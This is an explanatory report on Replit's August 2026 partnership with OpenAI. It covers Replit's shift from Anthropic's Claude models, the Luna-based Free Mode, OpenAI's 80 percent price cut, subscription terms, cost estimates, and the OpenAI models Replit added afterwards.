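# Replit's August 2026 partnership with OpenAI

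## Replit and its model suppliers before August 2026

Replit is a software company whose main product, Replit Agent, builds working applications from requests in plain language. It uses AI models from other companies. On 19 August 2026, Replit and one of those suppliers, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a closer partnership. Two months later, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that Replit had stopped working with another supplier, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. How far the partnership led to the break with Anthropic depends partly on what Replit was buying, and from whom, before August 2026.

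### The company and its agent

Masad started Replit in 2016 with his wife, the designer Haya Odeh. It grew out of repl.it, an open-source project he had helped to write as a young programmer in Jordan. He was trying to learn several new programming languages a year and wanted to be able to practise them in any web browser, according to *Replit*, a profile from the investment firm Contrary (Bello, Harrison and Chatterjee, 2025). For years the company's product was much the same, a website where beginners could write and run code without installing anything.

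The agent, which Replit launched in September 2024, moved the business towards people who may never read code. Journalists use the term "vibe coding" for describing the software one wants and letting an AI write it. Masad dislikes the term because the word "coding" puts off the customers he wants.

Bello and colleagues describe how the agent worked in early 2025. The user typed a description of an application, and the agent produced a plan that named the programming language, the ready-made packages and the general approach. The user could approve the plan or request a different one. The agent then installed what it needed, wrote a first version, saved a checkpoint the user could later restore, and prompted the user for feedback, which led to rounds of changes. If the application had to store information, the agent created a database. When the user pressed Deploy, the agent packaged the application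 and put it on Google Cloud, where other people could use it. By mid-2026 the agent could also test an application in a browser by itself and review its own code.

### What a request costs

Replit sends its requests for this work through an API, a paid interface that lets its software use another company's model. The model maker bills by the token, a small unit of text, and charges a higher rate for tokens the model generates than for tokens sent to it.

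An agent uses far more tokens than a chatbot because it calls the model repeatedly. It sends the user's request, the relevant code and the history so far, gets back an instruction such as an edit to a file, carries it out, and includes the result in the next call. ZenML's *Autonomous Coding Agent Evolution*, a summary of a 2025 talk by Replit's president, Michele Catasta, reports that a single prompt could reach 100,000 tokens and that the agent by then worked for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. Catasta ranked cost about equal to performance among his priorities, with speed a distant third, and admitted that he still worried about the bill.

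The choice of model makes a large difference to that bill. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, which the company previewed on 26 June 2026, comes in three sizes. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quotes the launch prices per million tokens: $5 for input and $30 for output for Sol, the strongest; $2.50 and $15 for Terra; and $1 and $6 for Luna, the cheapest. At those rates, the input for a 100,000-token prompt costs 50 cents on Sol and 10 cents on Luna, so forty such calls would cost $20 and $4 before any output. OpenAI takes 90 percent off the input price for text it has recently processed and stored, which lowers both totals but doesn't change the ratio between them. OpenAI cut Luna's price sharply on 30 July, which widened the gap. OpenAI also separates its own ChatGPT customers by model. Free users now get Luna by default, while Plus and Pro subscribers get Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving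 GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic's Claude models also come in tiers. Sonnet is the model for everyday work, and Opus is the tier above it. In June 2026 Anthropic added Claude Fable, then the most capable model it offered to the general public.

Replit recovers the money from its subscribers. Forlini (2026) reported in *Replit taps OpenAI’s low-cost Luna model for new ‘Free Mode’* that the Core plan costs $20 a month and the Pro plan $100. Subscribers get monthly credits to spend on agent work, publishing and database use, and Replit charges for any use beyond them. Replit's *Billing and refunds*, in a version written after August 2026, lists the Core plan's credits as $20 a month, the same as its price. In July 2025, Replit introduced "effort-based billing", which charges more for requests that take the agent more work (Replit, 2025).

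In Platformer's *Replit’s CEO on building a company that can run itself*, an interview from early August 2026, Masad complained that subscribers to products of this kind could not predict whether a prompt would cost $10, $20, or a whole month's credits. He had recently trained a model to estimate the cost in advance.

By then, Replit had become a customer worth competing for. It told Platformer that more than 50 million people build on it and that it was on course for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026, compared with revenue of $2.8 million in 2024. These are the company's own figures, and revenue is only a rough guide to its spending on models. Still, when a company that resells tokens grows that fast, the supplier of its default model gains a lot of traffic.

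### From GPT-3 to Claude

OpenAI was Replit's first model supplier. In July 2020 Masad received early access to GPT-3, OpenAI's general-purpose language model at the time, and had a working tool almost immediately. Replit called it a "code oracle" on its blog. It used GPT-3 to answer, in English, users' questions about what a piece of code did or how to improve it. A second tool fixed simple syntax errors that beginners get stuck on.

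A year later, in 2021, Replit announced that it was excited to "partner with OpenAI" in testing features built on Codex, OpenAI's model for code. The first, Explain Code, let users highlight a block of JavaScript or Python, read an explanation, and report whether it was good. The two companies were already calling what amounted to a beta test a partnership. OpenAI's *Replit expands access to software creation with GPT‑5.6 Luna* (2026) refers to this period when it describes Replit as an early user of GPT-3.

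Replit's next AI product was Ghostwriter, a 2022 coding assistant that doubled its user base, according to First Round Review's *Replit's Path to Product-Market Fit*. Anthropic became Replit's main model supplier with the agent that followed. According to Anthropic's *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*, Replit compared several models before choosing Claude. It bought access to Claude through Vertex AI, the Google Cloud service that offers AI models to businesses, so its main model ran with the company that already hosted its users' applications. Catasta called Claude "by far the best model available" for code. Anthropic also counted Replit among its major customers on Vertex AI worldwide and gave it early access to new features.

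The customer story is undated advertising on a supplier's website, but Replit's releases also point to its use of Claude models. The second version of the agent, released in February 2025, ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Three months later, Replit (2025) moved the agent to Claude Sonnet 4. In April 2026, Replit (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 for Power, the most capable of the agent's three main settings at the time. It did not name the models used for the other two, Lite and Economy.

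The agent always used other models alongside Claude. In the 2025 talk, Catasta described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the source of the agent's "IQ", while smaller, faster models handled side jobs where speed mattered more. Users couldn't choose the models, he said, because each one needs its own carefully tuned instructions, and going from one set to three would have meant a lot of extra work. His team had tried open models such as DeepSeek's but preferred to wait for the leading laboratories' next releases, which by then came every couple of months.

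Replit's reliance on Anthropic grew in June 2026, when Replit added Claude Fable 5 to its agent through a switch called High Effort. According to Replit's *Agent modes*, when the switch was on, the agent kept its usual model for ordinary work and called Fable 5 only when a request was "genuinely hard". This could roughly double the cost of the toughest tasks but often added little or nothing to the cost of simple ones.

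Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the US government placed it under export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, both inside the United States and abroad. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It restored access through its own services on 1 July and planned to restore it through Google Cloud and other resellers as quickly as possible. Anyone who had built on Fable 5 therefore went without it for nearly three weeks, and Replit may have waited longer if it still accessed Claude through Google.

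An interruption like that is an obvious reason to want other suppliers, but it is unclear whether it influenced Replit. Masad did not mention it in the Platformer interview, and Replit continued to deepen its ties with Anthropic during the suspension. On 19 June, Replit became available as a connector inside Claude (Replit, 2026). This let people create and change Replit applications from a Claude conversation, or send a mock-up from Anthropic's design tool to Replit to be turned into a working product.

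### Users get a choice of model

In late July Replit dropped its rule that users do not pick the model. The first model it offered, on 28 July, was Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI. Ji and Pedone reported in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* that K3 had just taken first place on a public leaderboard for front-end code, the part of a program that users see and click. Moonshot had released K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, only a day before Replit offered it, according to Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). When a model's weights are public, a company can run it on rented machines instead of buying every token from its maker.

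K3 also appeared in Replit Design, a screen-mockup tool that Replit launched the same month. The other models on its menu were Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and Replit's *Explore with different models* marks Fable 5 as recommended.

Masad was less deferential in the Platformer interview a few days later. The interviewer, Casey Newton, disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Masad credited Anthropic with the largest change of mind in his career. He had spent some 15 years trying to make coding easier to learn, but he said the arrival of Opus and the other new Claude models in 2025 convinced him that people no longer needed to learn it. On design, however, he thought Kimi was "actually now a better designer than Claude". He said Claude "jumps straight to code", while Kimi first reasons about the design.

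Masad also spoke of Anthropic as a competitor. He claimed that Replit had invented the coding agent and that Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent for programmers, was among the products that had copied it. When Newton mentioned redesigning his website with Claude Design, Masad listed what Replit did differently, including the choice of models. None of this suggests that he was about to drop Anthropic as a supplier. He complained about the sprawl of features in both ChatGPT and Claude, and he mentioned no coming deal with OpenAI. The interview does show that by early August he no longer regarded Claude as the best at everything and was treating the freedom to switch models as a selling point.

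On 31 July Replit had extended that freedom to the agent itself. A new control let users choose the "primary model", the one that does most of a task, from a list that depended on whether they had selected Lite, Economy or Power. The full catalogue is in Replit's *Model selector*, an undated documentation page that has the three settings of 31 July and no trace of Free Mode, and so very probably describes the weeks just before the OpenAI announcement. It has seventeen models from six makers:

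| Maker | Lite | Economy | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | none | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 4.8 Fast, Claude Opus 5, Opus 5 Fast |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna Fast, GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | none |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.7 | none | Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash | none | none |
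| Z.ai | none | GLM 5.2 | none |

A beta feature ran the same prompt through up to four models side by side, for about the price of four separate runs. In 2025, Catasta had been reluctant to maintain three sets of instructions. A year later, Replit had either done that work several times over or found that newer models no longer required it. Either way, replacing one supplier with another had become much easier. In June, Replit had named Claude Fable 5 as the model the agent would call for the hardest work, but the same passage in the new documentation refers only to the agent's "most capable frontier models".

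The catalogue is a poor guide to how much Replit paid each supplier. Not every account had the new control yet, and the agent picked a model for each request automatically unless the user chose otherwise, so a listed model could receive almost no work. The distribution of models across the three settings is more informative. Anthropic supplied seven of the seventeen models, more than any other company, and five of the seven in Power, the setting for the agent's most demanding work. OpenAI supplied four and was the only maker with a model in every setting. Anthropic had no models in Lite, which Replit reserved for quick edits with fast, lightweight models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was one of the four options there.

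## What the two companies announced on 19 August 2026

Replit and OpenAI announced their closer partnership alongside Free Mode, a setting of Replit Agent that lets subscribers chat, plan and build within their subscription's allowance instead of spending credits. OpenAI published a page about Replit on its website. Masad and Catasta wrote an 849-word post for Replit's blog, and Plushcap's *Replit Introduces Free Mode to Expand What is Possible with AI* condenses that post into a paragraph. Fortune reported the joint announcement as an exclusive, and its reporter, Forlini, quoted Catasta and Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's head of core products and platform.

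### The stated terms

The accounts overlap less than one might expect of a joint announcement:

| Term | OpenAI's page | Replit's post, in Plushcap's summary | Forlini's article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free Mode runs on GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | Yes | Yes, and on no other model |
| Free Mode is the default | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, for Core and Pro |
| Harder tasks go elsewhere | To GPT-5.6 Sol | To Power Mode or Max Mode | To a model the article does not name |
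| More joint products will follow | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes |

Only the choice of Luna appears in all three. Masad confirmed it in a quotation on OpenAI's page, and Forlini added that Luna was the only model behind Free Mode, although people who build on Replit can usually choose among many. Replit's help page on Free Mode, however, doesn't name a model. Elsewhere in its documentation, Replit tells users only that it selects the model for each request and that they can't. Under the product's rules, Replit can therefore replace Luna with another model.

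Forlini reported that Free Mode was now the default for Core and Pro subscribers, an approach Catasta called "radical". This probably matters most for how much work reaches OpenAI, since many people never change a default. Replit's help page, which the company wrote shortly before the launch, confirms the default for those plans and lists it for the Starter plan too. The launch changed less for Starter users, who kept their existing limits and already had Free Mode under the name Lite. Enterprise workspaces instead have a single automatic mode that picks from the models their administrators allow.

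Replit renamed its paid settings at the same time. Economy became Power Mode, and the old Power became Max Mode.

Only OpenAI named a model for harder work. When a task needs more advanced reasoning, it wrote, Replit "can route it to GPT‑5.6 Sol" and then return to Luna with the project's context intact. Catasta described the same step to Forlini without naming a model or its maker. The announcement didn't oblige Replit to prefer Sol, and Anthropic had supplied most of the models in Replit's top setting, so a hard request that left Free Mode could just as well have gone to Claude.

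The promise of further launches also appears only in Forlini's article. She wrote that both companies plan to work on several future products, and she quoted one speaker as saying, "This is the first of many launches we're going to be doing together." The article identifies the speaker only as "he". He was almost certainly Catasta, because he talked of working "more and more closely with OpenAI" and the article quotes nobody else from Replit. He gave no product, date or number.

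### What the companies did not disclose

Neither OpenAI's page nor Forlini's article gives any of the following:

- the price Replit pays for Luna or Sol, or any discount from the public rates
- the length of the arrangement
- a minimum volume that Replit has to buy
- exclusivity in either direction
- an investment by one company in the other
- a duty on Replit to reduce or end its use of other suppliers

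Plushcap's summary of the Replit post has none of these terms either, though a one-paragraph summary could easily leave one out.

"Partnership" here means a product launch and a stated intention to launch more products. No contract between the two companies is public. Replit must have some agreement with OpenAI, since it pays for access to the models, but OpenAI's standard developer terms could cover everything they announced. OpenAI's page is laid out like a customer story, with a box that gives Replit's size, region and industry and lists the product it uses as "API". Replit used the word "partner" just as loosely in 2021.

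The public evidence suggests but doesn't prove that Replit pays OpenAI's ordinary rate. Masad thanked OpenAI for "the price cuts that you made recently" and said they made it possible to offer Free Mode to millions of users. Those cuts came on 30 July, when OpenAI lowered Luna's price by 80 percent for every developer who uses its API. If they were enough to make Free Mode affordable, Replit didn't need a private discount. It may have had one anyway, since Replit is large enough to ask for one and OpenAI would have good reason to keep it secret from other customers.

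OpenAI did not reserve its models for Replit. Five days after the launch, OpenAI's *Advancing price-performance for developers with GPT‑5.6 in Kiro* (2026) announced that Sol, Terra and Luna were available in Kiro, a rival coding agent from Amazon. Replit did not appear to be bound to OpenAI either, since it continued to offer other makers' models. Free Mode had a single supplier, but Replit could have chosen this for cost and engineering reasons, without a contract clause requiring it.

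The last item on the list matters most for what happened in October. *Replit adota OpenAI como padrão e abandona Anthropic* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that Masad then gave cost and performance as his reasons for making OpenAI the default and dropping Anthropic. The August statements do not suggest that a contract required him to do so, but this is weak evidence that none did, because companies seldom announce that they have agreed to stop buying from a competitor.

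The joint announcement is good evidence of what the companies publicly committed to, because each let the other describe the deal. Neither could easily deny later that Luna was the model behind Free Mode or that they had promised more launches. Repetition across the accounts adds little further evidence. Altman's only quotation appears on OpenAI's page and again in Forlini's article, where she identifies it as a statement for the occasion. Catasta and Sottiaux told Fortune more than the prepared material included, but both were speaking to promote the launch.

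### What each side wanted

Masad presented the deal as a matter of access, calling software "such an empowering tool" and saying he wanted a hundred times as many people to be able to build it. OpenAI said the cost of models was one of the last barriers to that. Altman hoped for "another renaissance-level entrepreneurial boom" once anyone with internet access could build a product or a company. A supplier agreement could not be held to either aim. Free Mode was a modest step towards both, and Core and Pro subscribers still paid for it through their monthly fee.

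Catasta told Forlini that many tasks don't need the most advanced models, and that smaller ones are faster and cheaper. He called Luna "very powerful and reliable". Sottiaux, speaking for OpenAI, similarly said that customers should use the right model for the outcome they want, and that OpenAI was trying to give people more for the same money each month. He attributed the price cut to greater efficiency in running the model. This is only the seller's explanation, but if it's right, the lower price Replit pays is more likely to last than a promotional one, because it reflects lower costs.

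Replit's commercial interest is fairly easy to infer. In Power and Max Mode, a subscriber's credits cover the model bill. In Free Mode, Replit pays for the tokens the agent uses, and the subscriber's monthly fee doesn't change with usage. The allowance caps Replit's cost, and a cheap model lets it afford a useful allowance. In return, Replit gets a product that people can open without worrying about the bill, a worry Masad had complained about to Platformer a few weeks earlier. Forlini recalls that Altman has imagined AI as a public utility, metered like water or electricity. In Free Mode, that metering applies to Replit but not to the subscriber.

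According to Plushcap, the post by Masad and Catasta also presented the redesigned product as one workspace for brainstorming, analysis, planning and building, so that people would depend less on separate AI tools. ChatGPT is the best known of those tools, so Replit was using OpenAI's model to compete with OpenAI's own chatbot. OpenAI also sells a coding agent, Codex. This makes competition a weaker explanation for Replit's later break with Anthropic. Masad regarded Anthropic as a competitor, but Replit moved closer to OpenAI, which was also a competitor.

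The partnership brought OpenAI more volume and advertised what a business could do at Luna's new price. OpenAI had cut that price only weeks after releasing the model, whereas its earlier cuts had tended to come months after a release. 杨's *OpenAI：免费版升级为GPT-5.6 Luna，付费版模型强化*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, attributes the quick cut to pressure from cheap open models. A week after the cut, OpenAI had also announced unlimited text conversations for ChatGPT's free users, with Luna as the default model.

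The partnership also gave OpenAI a better position inside Replit, because its Luna model no longer shared the cheapest setting with models from Google, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Anthropic had no model in that setting, so it stood to lose work only if subscribers who used to start in a more expensive setting now started in Free Mode and stayed there. Forlini's article has no figure for how much work that might be.

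### The promised launches

There has been little public sign since then of the promised "many launches". Replit's next big release came on 26 August, when *Intelligent Model Routing* (2026) introduced a system that picks a model for each task by weighing quality, speed and cost. Replit published the post under its own team's name, and there is no sign that OpenAI took part. The feature also fits a little awkwardly with a closer partnership, because such a system can move work away from OpenAI whenever another company's model seems better value.

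In September Replit offered GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, a day after its release. This is weak evidence of a joint launch, because Replit had added Moonshot's Kimi K3 just as fast in July without an announced partnership.

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) counts more than 20 major announcements at the company's developer conference on 29 September, and none of its headings mentions Replit. Two of the new programmes could still have included it. One lets people use their ChatGPT plan's allowance in other companies' products. The other is a marketplace where businesses can buy partners' software with money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (赛博禅心, 2026), a Chinese account of the event, gives 16 partners for the first programme and 32 for the second, while *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) gives about 15 for the first.

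The ChatGPT allowance would suit Replit particularly well, because Replit would no longer have to pay for tokens out of a $20 subscription if the subscriber's ChatGPT plan covered them. It is unclear whether Replit joined. OpenAI's help page for Sign in with ChatGPT, the related feature that lets people log in to other products with a ChatGPT account, lists six initial partners: Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel. Replit is not among them, though OpenAI was still adding partners when it wrote the page.

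The two companies also have a Replit app inside ChatGPT that turns a conversation into a working application. Replit bills that work as ordinary agent use, whatever ChatGPT plan the customer has. The app is older than the August announcement, so it can't count towards the promise. Free Mode is therefore the only launch that both companies clearly presented as a product of the closer partnership.

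## Luna's price cut and what subscribers received

How much Replit can offer in Free Mode depends on the price of Luna, which fell by 80 percent on 30 July 2026, twenty days before the launch. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) lists the new rates as 20 cents per million input tokens, down from $1, and $1.20 per million output tokens, down from $6. The discounted rate for cached input, or stored text, fell from 10 cents to 2 cents, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Terra became 20 percent cheaper and Sol's price stayed the same, so Luna went from a fifth of Sol's price to a twenty-fifth.

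### Why OpenAI cut the price

OpenAI said it cut Luna's price because the model had become cheaper to run. Sottiaux told Forlini that the cut did not come from an influx of new computing supply. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the engineering, under human direction. It rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's calculations on its chips, which helped lower serving costs by 20 percent. It also ran hundreds of experiments on how the system generates tokens, which made token generation more than 15 percent more efficient. Willison quotes OpenAI's account of a third kind of saving, in which Sol looked for calculations that the system could do in advance, do in parallel or skip.

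These gains are too small to explain the whole price cut. OpenAI gave figures for two of them, which together lower the cost by about 30 percent if they are independent. It also credits better routing of work among its machines but gives no figure for that. If efficiency alone explained the cut, Terra and Sol would probably have become much cheaper too.

OpenAI may have cut Luna's price partly because it was high to begin with. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna*, the model's reference page for developers, places it roughly in the "nano" tier of the earlier GPT-5 families. GPT-5.4 nano costs 20 cents for input and $1.25 for output, almost exactly Luna's price after the cut, so Luna launched at about five times the usual price for its tier. Pressure from cheap open models probably mattered too. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80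 percent cut* both point to Chinese competitors in particular.

The lower price has lasted. OpenAI's later price list also includes a successor, GPT-6 Luna, which is even cheaper at 10 cents for input and 50 cents for output.

Luna's price cut also applied outside Replit. Amazon, which resells OpenAI's models through its Bedrock service, passed on the same reduction from the same day (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces up to 80% lower prices for OpenAI GPT‑5.6 models*, 2026). OpenAI also made Luna use up less of its own customers' plan allowances in Codex.

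A week later, OpenAI announced unlimited text chats for ChatGPT's free plan and for Go, a cheap paid plan, with Luna as the default model. Guardrails against abuse applied, and OpenAI kept limits on file uploads, images and other tools. Bonifacic (2026) confirmed in *ChatGPT*, a guide for Engadget readers, that the unlimited chats had arrived by 12 August. ChatGPT's free plan has no token price, so it is weaker evidence than Amazon's price list that every business paid the same rate, but it does show that OpenAI could afford to give Luna away on a very large scale a week before Replit launched Free Mode.

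OpenAI's announcement of the cut quoted Catasta, who called Luna "the closest we've come to intelligence too cheap to meter" and said it made possible uses Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. OpenAI must have collected that quotation before 30 July, so Replit very probably knew that a cheaper Luna was coming and may already have been planning Free Mode around it.

### What a session costs

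The following example is only an illustration, because Replit's own rate and the number of tokens its agent uses in a typical session are not public.

Suppose a session makes forty calls to the model, and each call adds 5,000 tokens to the history. The prompt grows from 5,000 tokens to 200,000, and the forty prompts total 4.1 million tokens. Only 200,000 of those are new. OpenAI bills the rest, which is history the agent resends, at the cached rate. It charges a quarter more for new text than for ordinary input, to cover storage. The model writes 2,000 tokens per call, or 80,000 in all.

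| | Tokens | Before 30 July | After 30 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, with storage | 200,000 | $0.25 | $0.05 |
| Cached input | 3,900,000 | $0.39 | $0.08 |
| Output | 80,000 | $0.48 | $0.10 |
| Whole session | 4,180,000 | $1.12 | $0.22 |
| Sessions for $20 | | 17 | 89 |

The old price of any session is five times the new one, because OpenAI cut all the rates by the same proportion. The number of sessions that $20 buys is much less certain. If the cache never worked, a session would cost $4.58 at the old price and 92 cents at the new one, so $20 would buy four sessions before the cut and 21 after it. The example also leaves out the cost of the machines on which Replit runs the agent and tests the applications.

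Replit can't spend a subscriber's whole fee on Luna, because Core subscribers already get $20 in credits for their $20 fee. The money for Free Mode has to come from whatever Replit earns on those credits, credits that subscribers never use, charges for extra use, or investors. If Replit set aside $5 a month for each Core subscriber, that would pay for about one session a week at Luna's old price and about five at the new price. One session a week would be a poor default for a product people use daily. In this sense the cut made Free Mode affordable, which fits what Masad and Catasta both said about the launch.

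### What each plan includes

Some Replit customers had wanted a product like this. In *Monthly Plans with Usage Limits*, a thread on Replit's user forum, one user asked for limits that reset every five hours and every week, with warnings, as in Codex and Claude Code. Another replied that Replit pays its suppliers by the token and so has to bill its users that way. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own models, so they can more easily offer a flat fee. Free Mode gave subscribers almost exactly what the first user had asked for, but only for work on the cheapest model.

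Replit's current billing page and its other plan pages give these terms:

| | Starter | Core | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | None | $20, or $17 if paid yearly | $100 |
| Credits for paid agent work | None | $20 a month, which expire monthly | An amount that depends on the tier; unused credits last two more months |
| Free Mode allowance | Limited | Resets every five hours, with a weekly limit | Resets every five hours, with a higher weekly limit |
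| Options at the limit | Wait or upgrade | Wait, or pay for Power or Max Mode | Wait, or pay for Power or Max Mode |

Replit's documentation doesn't give the size of any of these allowances. A usage page in their settings shows subscribers how much they have left, and Replit warns them as they near the limit. Replit's *Build with Free Mode* advises splitting a large feature into small requests to make the allowance last, so big requests presumably use more of it.

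The five-hour limit stops a subscriber from using a week's allowance in one afternoon, and the weekly limit caps the total usage Replit has to pay for. Together, they probably suit people who build a little every day better than those who save their projects for the weekend.

The free Starter plan has changed the most. Before Free Mode, its users received daily agent credits up to a monthly cap and could use only a lighter version of the agent meant for quick edits, according to an earlier edition of Replit's *Starter Plan*. Replit's documentation from around the launch is inconsistent about whether Starter includes Free Mode. *Build with Free Mode* lists it as part of Core and Pro and doesn't mention Starter, while *Get the most out of Free Mode* includes all three plans. A comparison table on Replit's Core page also includes Starter, with a daily cap.

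In November 2026 Replit closed the Starter plan to new users. Existing users keep a limited allowance, according to the current version of Replit's *Starter plan*. New users who qualify can try Core for three days after entering a payment method. After that, they must pay at least $17 a month to use Free Mode.

### Whether Free Mode is free

Most people have to pay for a subscription to use Free Mode, which is an obvious objection to its name. Replit acknowledges on its help page that Free Mode "is not a free plan on its own," and Forlini made the same point in her report on the launch.

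For someone who already subscribes, though, "free" is reasonably accurate, because an extra request costs nothing while the allowance lasts. If the agent judges that a paid mode would do better, it asks before switching, and the subscriber can decline and stay in Free Mode. Permission covers one request, and then the agent returns to Free Mode. The difference is clearest in planning, because Replit charges for a plan in Power and Max Mode even if the agent changes no code.

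The allowance also seems to come on top of Core's existing credits. The earlier edition of the Starter page, from before Free Mode, lists those credits as $20 a month, so Replit apparently didn't reduce them to pay for the new setting. Subscribers who use Free Mode for routine work can save their credits for harder jobs.

Subscribers still spend credits to publish an application, store its files and run its database, even if the agent built all of it in Free Mode. Video generation requires a paid mode, as does Routines, a feature that needs a budget for each run. When an application itself calls a model such as Claude or ChatGPT through Replit, the subscriber pays the model maker's public rate out of credits, according to Replit's *AI billing*.

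The objection is stronger for people who don't yet subscribe. OpenAI presented Free Mode as a way for "anyone" to turn ideas into software, but since November it has required a paid subscription after a three-day trial. People who only want to talk through an idea can use Luna in ChatGPT without a subscription or a limit on text. Replit charges for an agent that has the context of the user's project and can build it.

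### "Up to 30 times more"

According to Plushcap's summary of the post by Masad and Catasta, Free Mode lets Core subscribers create up to 30 times more without spending credits on routine work. The AI Leverage, a newsletter with tips for using AI products, reports Replit's claim as 30 times more "than before" and adds a figure of up to 30 hours of chat a month. Neither source specifies which model or setting subscribers used before or how Replit measures what they create.

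After an 80 percent price cut, the same money buys five times as many tokens, so the cut alone can't produce a factor of 30. A change of model could account for much of the rest. In a smaller example from the forum post about the price cut, OpenAI was moving Codex's automatic review of risky actions from GPT-5.4 to Luna, and expected the change of model and the lower price together to make it about ten times cheaper.

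Several baselines are possible for Replit's claim, and public figures allow a rough estimate for four of them:

| What Luna replaces | Work for the same money on Luna |
|---|---|
| Luna at its launch price | 5 times as much |
| Leading models of a year earlier | About 17 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol at its price on 30 July | 25 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | Nearly 100 times |

The first and third figures follow from list prices. The other two are OpenAI's own estimates of cost per task, and the one for Fable 5 comes from a single test of professional work, Agents' Last Exam. The Sol figure has since fallen to between 17 and 20, because a later OpenAI price list had Sol on promotion at $4 for input and $20 for output.

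A factor of 30 is therefore possible if the comparison is with a mixture of expensive models, but hard to believe if it is with Luna itself. At Luna's new list price, 30 times the work that $20 bought on Luna before the cut would cost Replit $120 a month, six times what a Core subscriber pays. Thirty times the work that $20 bought on Sol would cost $24, which is still more than the fee, although few subscribers would use their whole allowance. Replit also sets its own charges for agent work, so $20 in credits may have bought much less than $20 worth of tokens, which would make a large multiple easier to reach.

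The 30 hours of chat would be easier for a subscriber to check, since they come to about seven hours a week. But the newsletter doesn't specify whether an hour means time spent typing and reading or time the agent spends working, and the two could use very different numbers of tokens.

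## Which OpenAI models Replit adopted and how the agent uses them

Replit's catalogue already included four versions of GPT-5.6 in late July, and subscribers could choose any of them. The August partnership added no new OpenAI model, but Free Mode probably increased the use of one version, Luna, because new sessions now started with Luna. Replit added newer OpenAI models in September and October.

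### OpenAI's models on Replit by date

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI model | Use on Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | GPT-5.6 Luna, Luna Fast, Terra and Sol | Manual choice in the agent's old settings |
| 19 August | GPT-5.6 Luna | The model behind Free Mode at launch |
| 19 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's example of a model for tasks too hard for Free Mode |
| 4 September | GPT-6 Astra | Available to users' own apps; its role in the agent is unclear |
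| 25 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna Fast | Manual choice for building and designing with the agent |
| 2 October | GPT-6.1 Sol | Manual choice in Max Mode |
| 30 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Manual choice in Power Mode |

The last three rows of the table come from Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Replit's weekly changelogs and lists no further OpenAI models up to 13 November. Replit publishes the changelog on Fridays, so a model may have reached users several days before its date in the table. Free Mode and intelligent model routing both launched two days before they appeared in the changelog.

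The 25 September entry doesn't assign GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna Fast to a mode. If Replit added them to the same modes as their GPT-5.6 predecessors, Sol is in Max Mode and Luna Fast is in Power Mode. Replit limits the Fast versions to Pro and Enterprise plans. In the same five weeks, Replit also added Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 to the agent.

It is unclear whether Replit's agent used Astra. The model became available on Replit on 4 September, a day after OpenAI released it, but no entry in Replit's changelog up to 13 November mentions it. This is only weak evidence that the agent didn't use it, because the changelog entry on Free Mode doesn't mention Luna either. Replit does list Astra among the models that users' own apps can call.

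### Models for the agent and models for users' apps

A Replit project can involve two unrelated models. One runs the agent, which writes and tests the code. The other works inside the finished app, for example answering a shop's customers, and runs only when someone uses the app. A subscriber can have Luna build an app that calls Claude, or the reverse.

Replit supplies models for apps through a service called AI Integrations and manages the accounts with the model makers. When someone requests a new app with an AI feature, the agent connects the app to this service automatically, but it asks before connecting an existing app. Users can instead supply their own key, the password that identifies a customer to a model maker, and pay the maker directly. Core subscribers can use AI Integrations straight away, while administrators of Pro and Enterprise organisations have to switch it on.

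Replit's list of models for apps, last updated on 2 October, has 18 OpenAI models for text and reasoning, from the old GPT-4o to Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also has ten Claude models, but not Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 5.5, both of which Replit had offered in the agent by then. The list is therefore poor evidence of which models the agent uses.

### Free, Power and Max Mode

Replit Agent has had three modes since 19 August. Each mode sets a range of cost and capability, and a model does the work within that range.

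| | Free Mode | Power Mode | Max Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier name | Lite, for Starter users | Economy | Power |
| Intended work | Questions, plans, first versions and routine changes | Most building work | Large projects and hard problems |
| Paid for with | The plan's allowance | Credits | Credits |
| Who picks the model | Replit | Replit or the subscriber | Replit or the subscriber |
| OpenAI models on the menu in late August | No menu | GPT-5.6 Luna Fast and Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol |

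Older documents are easy to misread because the mode names have changed. When Replit put Claude Opus 4.7 in "Power" in April, that was the top setting, which is now Max. The new Power Mode replaced Economy Mode. Replit's *Select the right Agent Mode* lists it at the same price, and elsewhere in its documentation Replit promises "the same or better performance".

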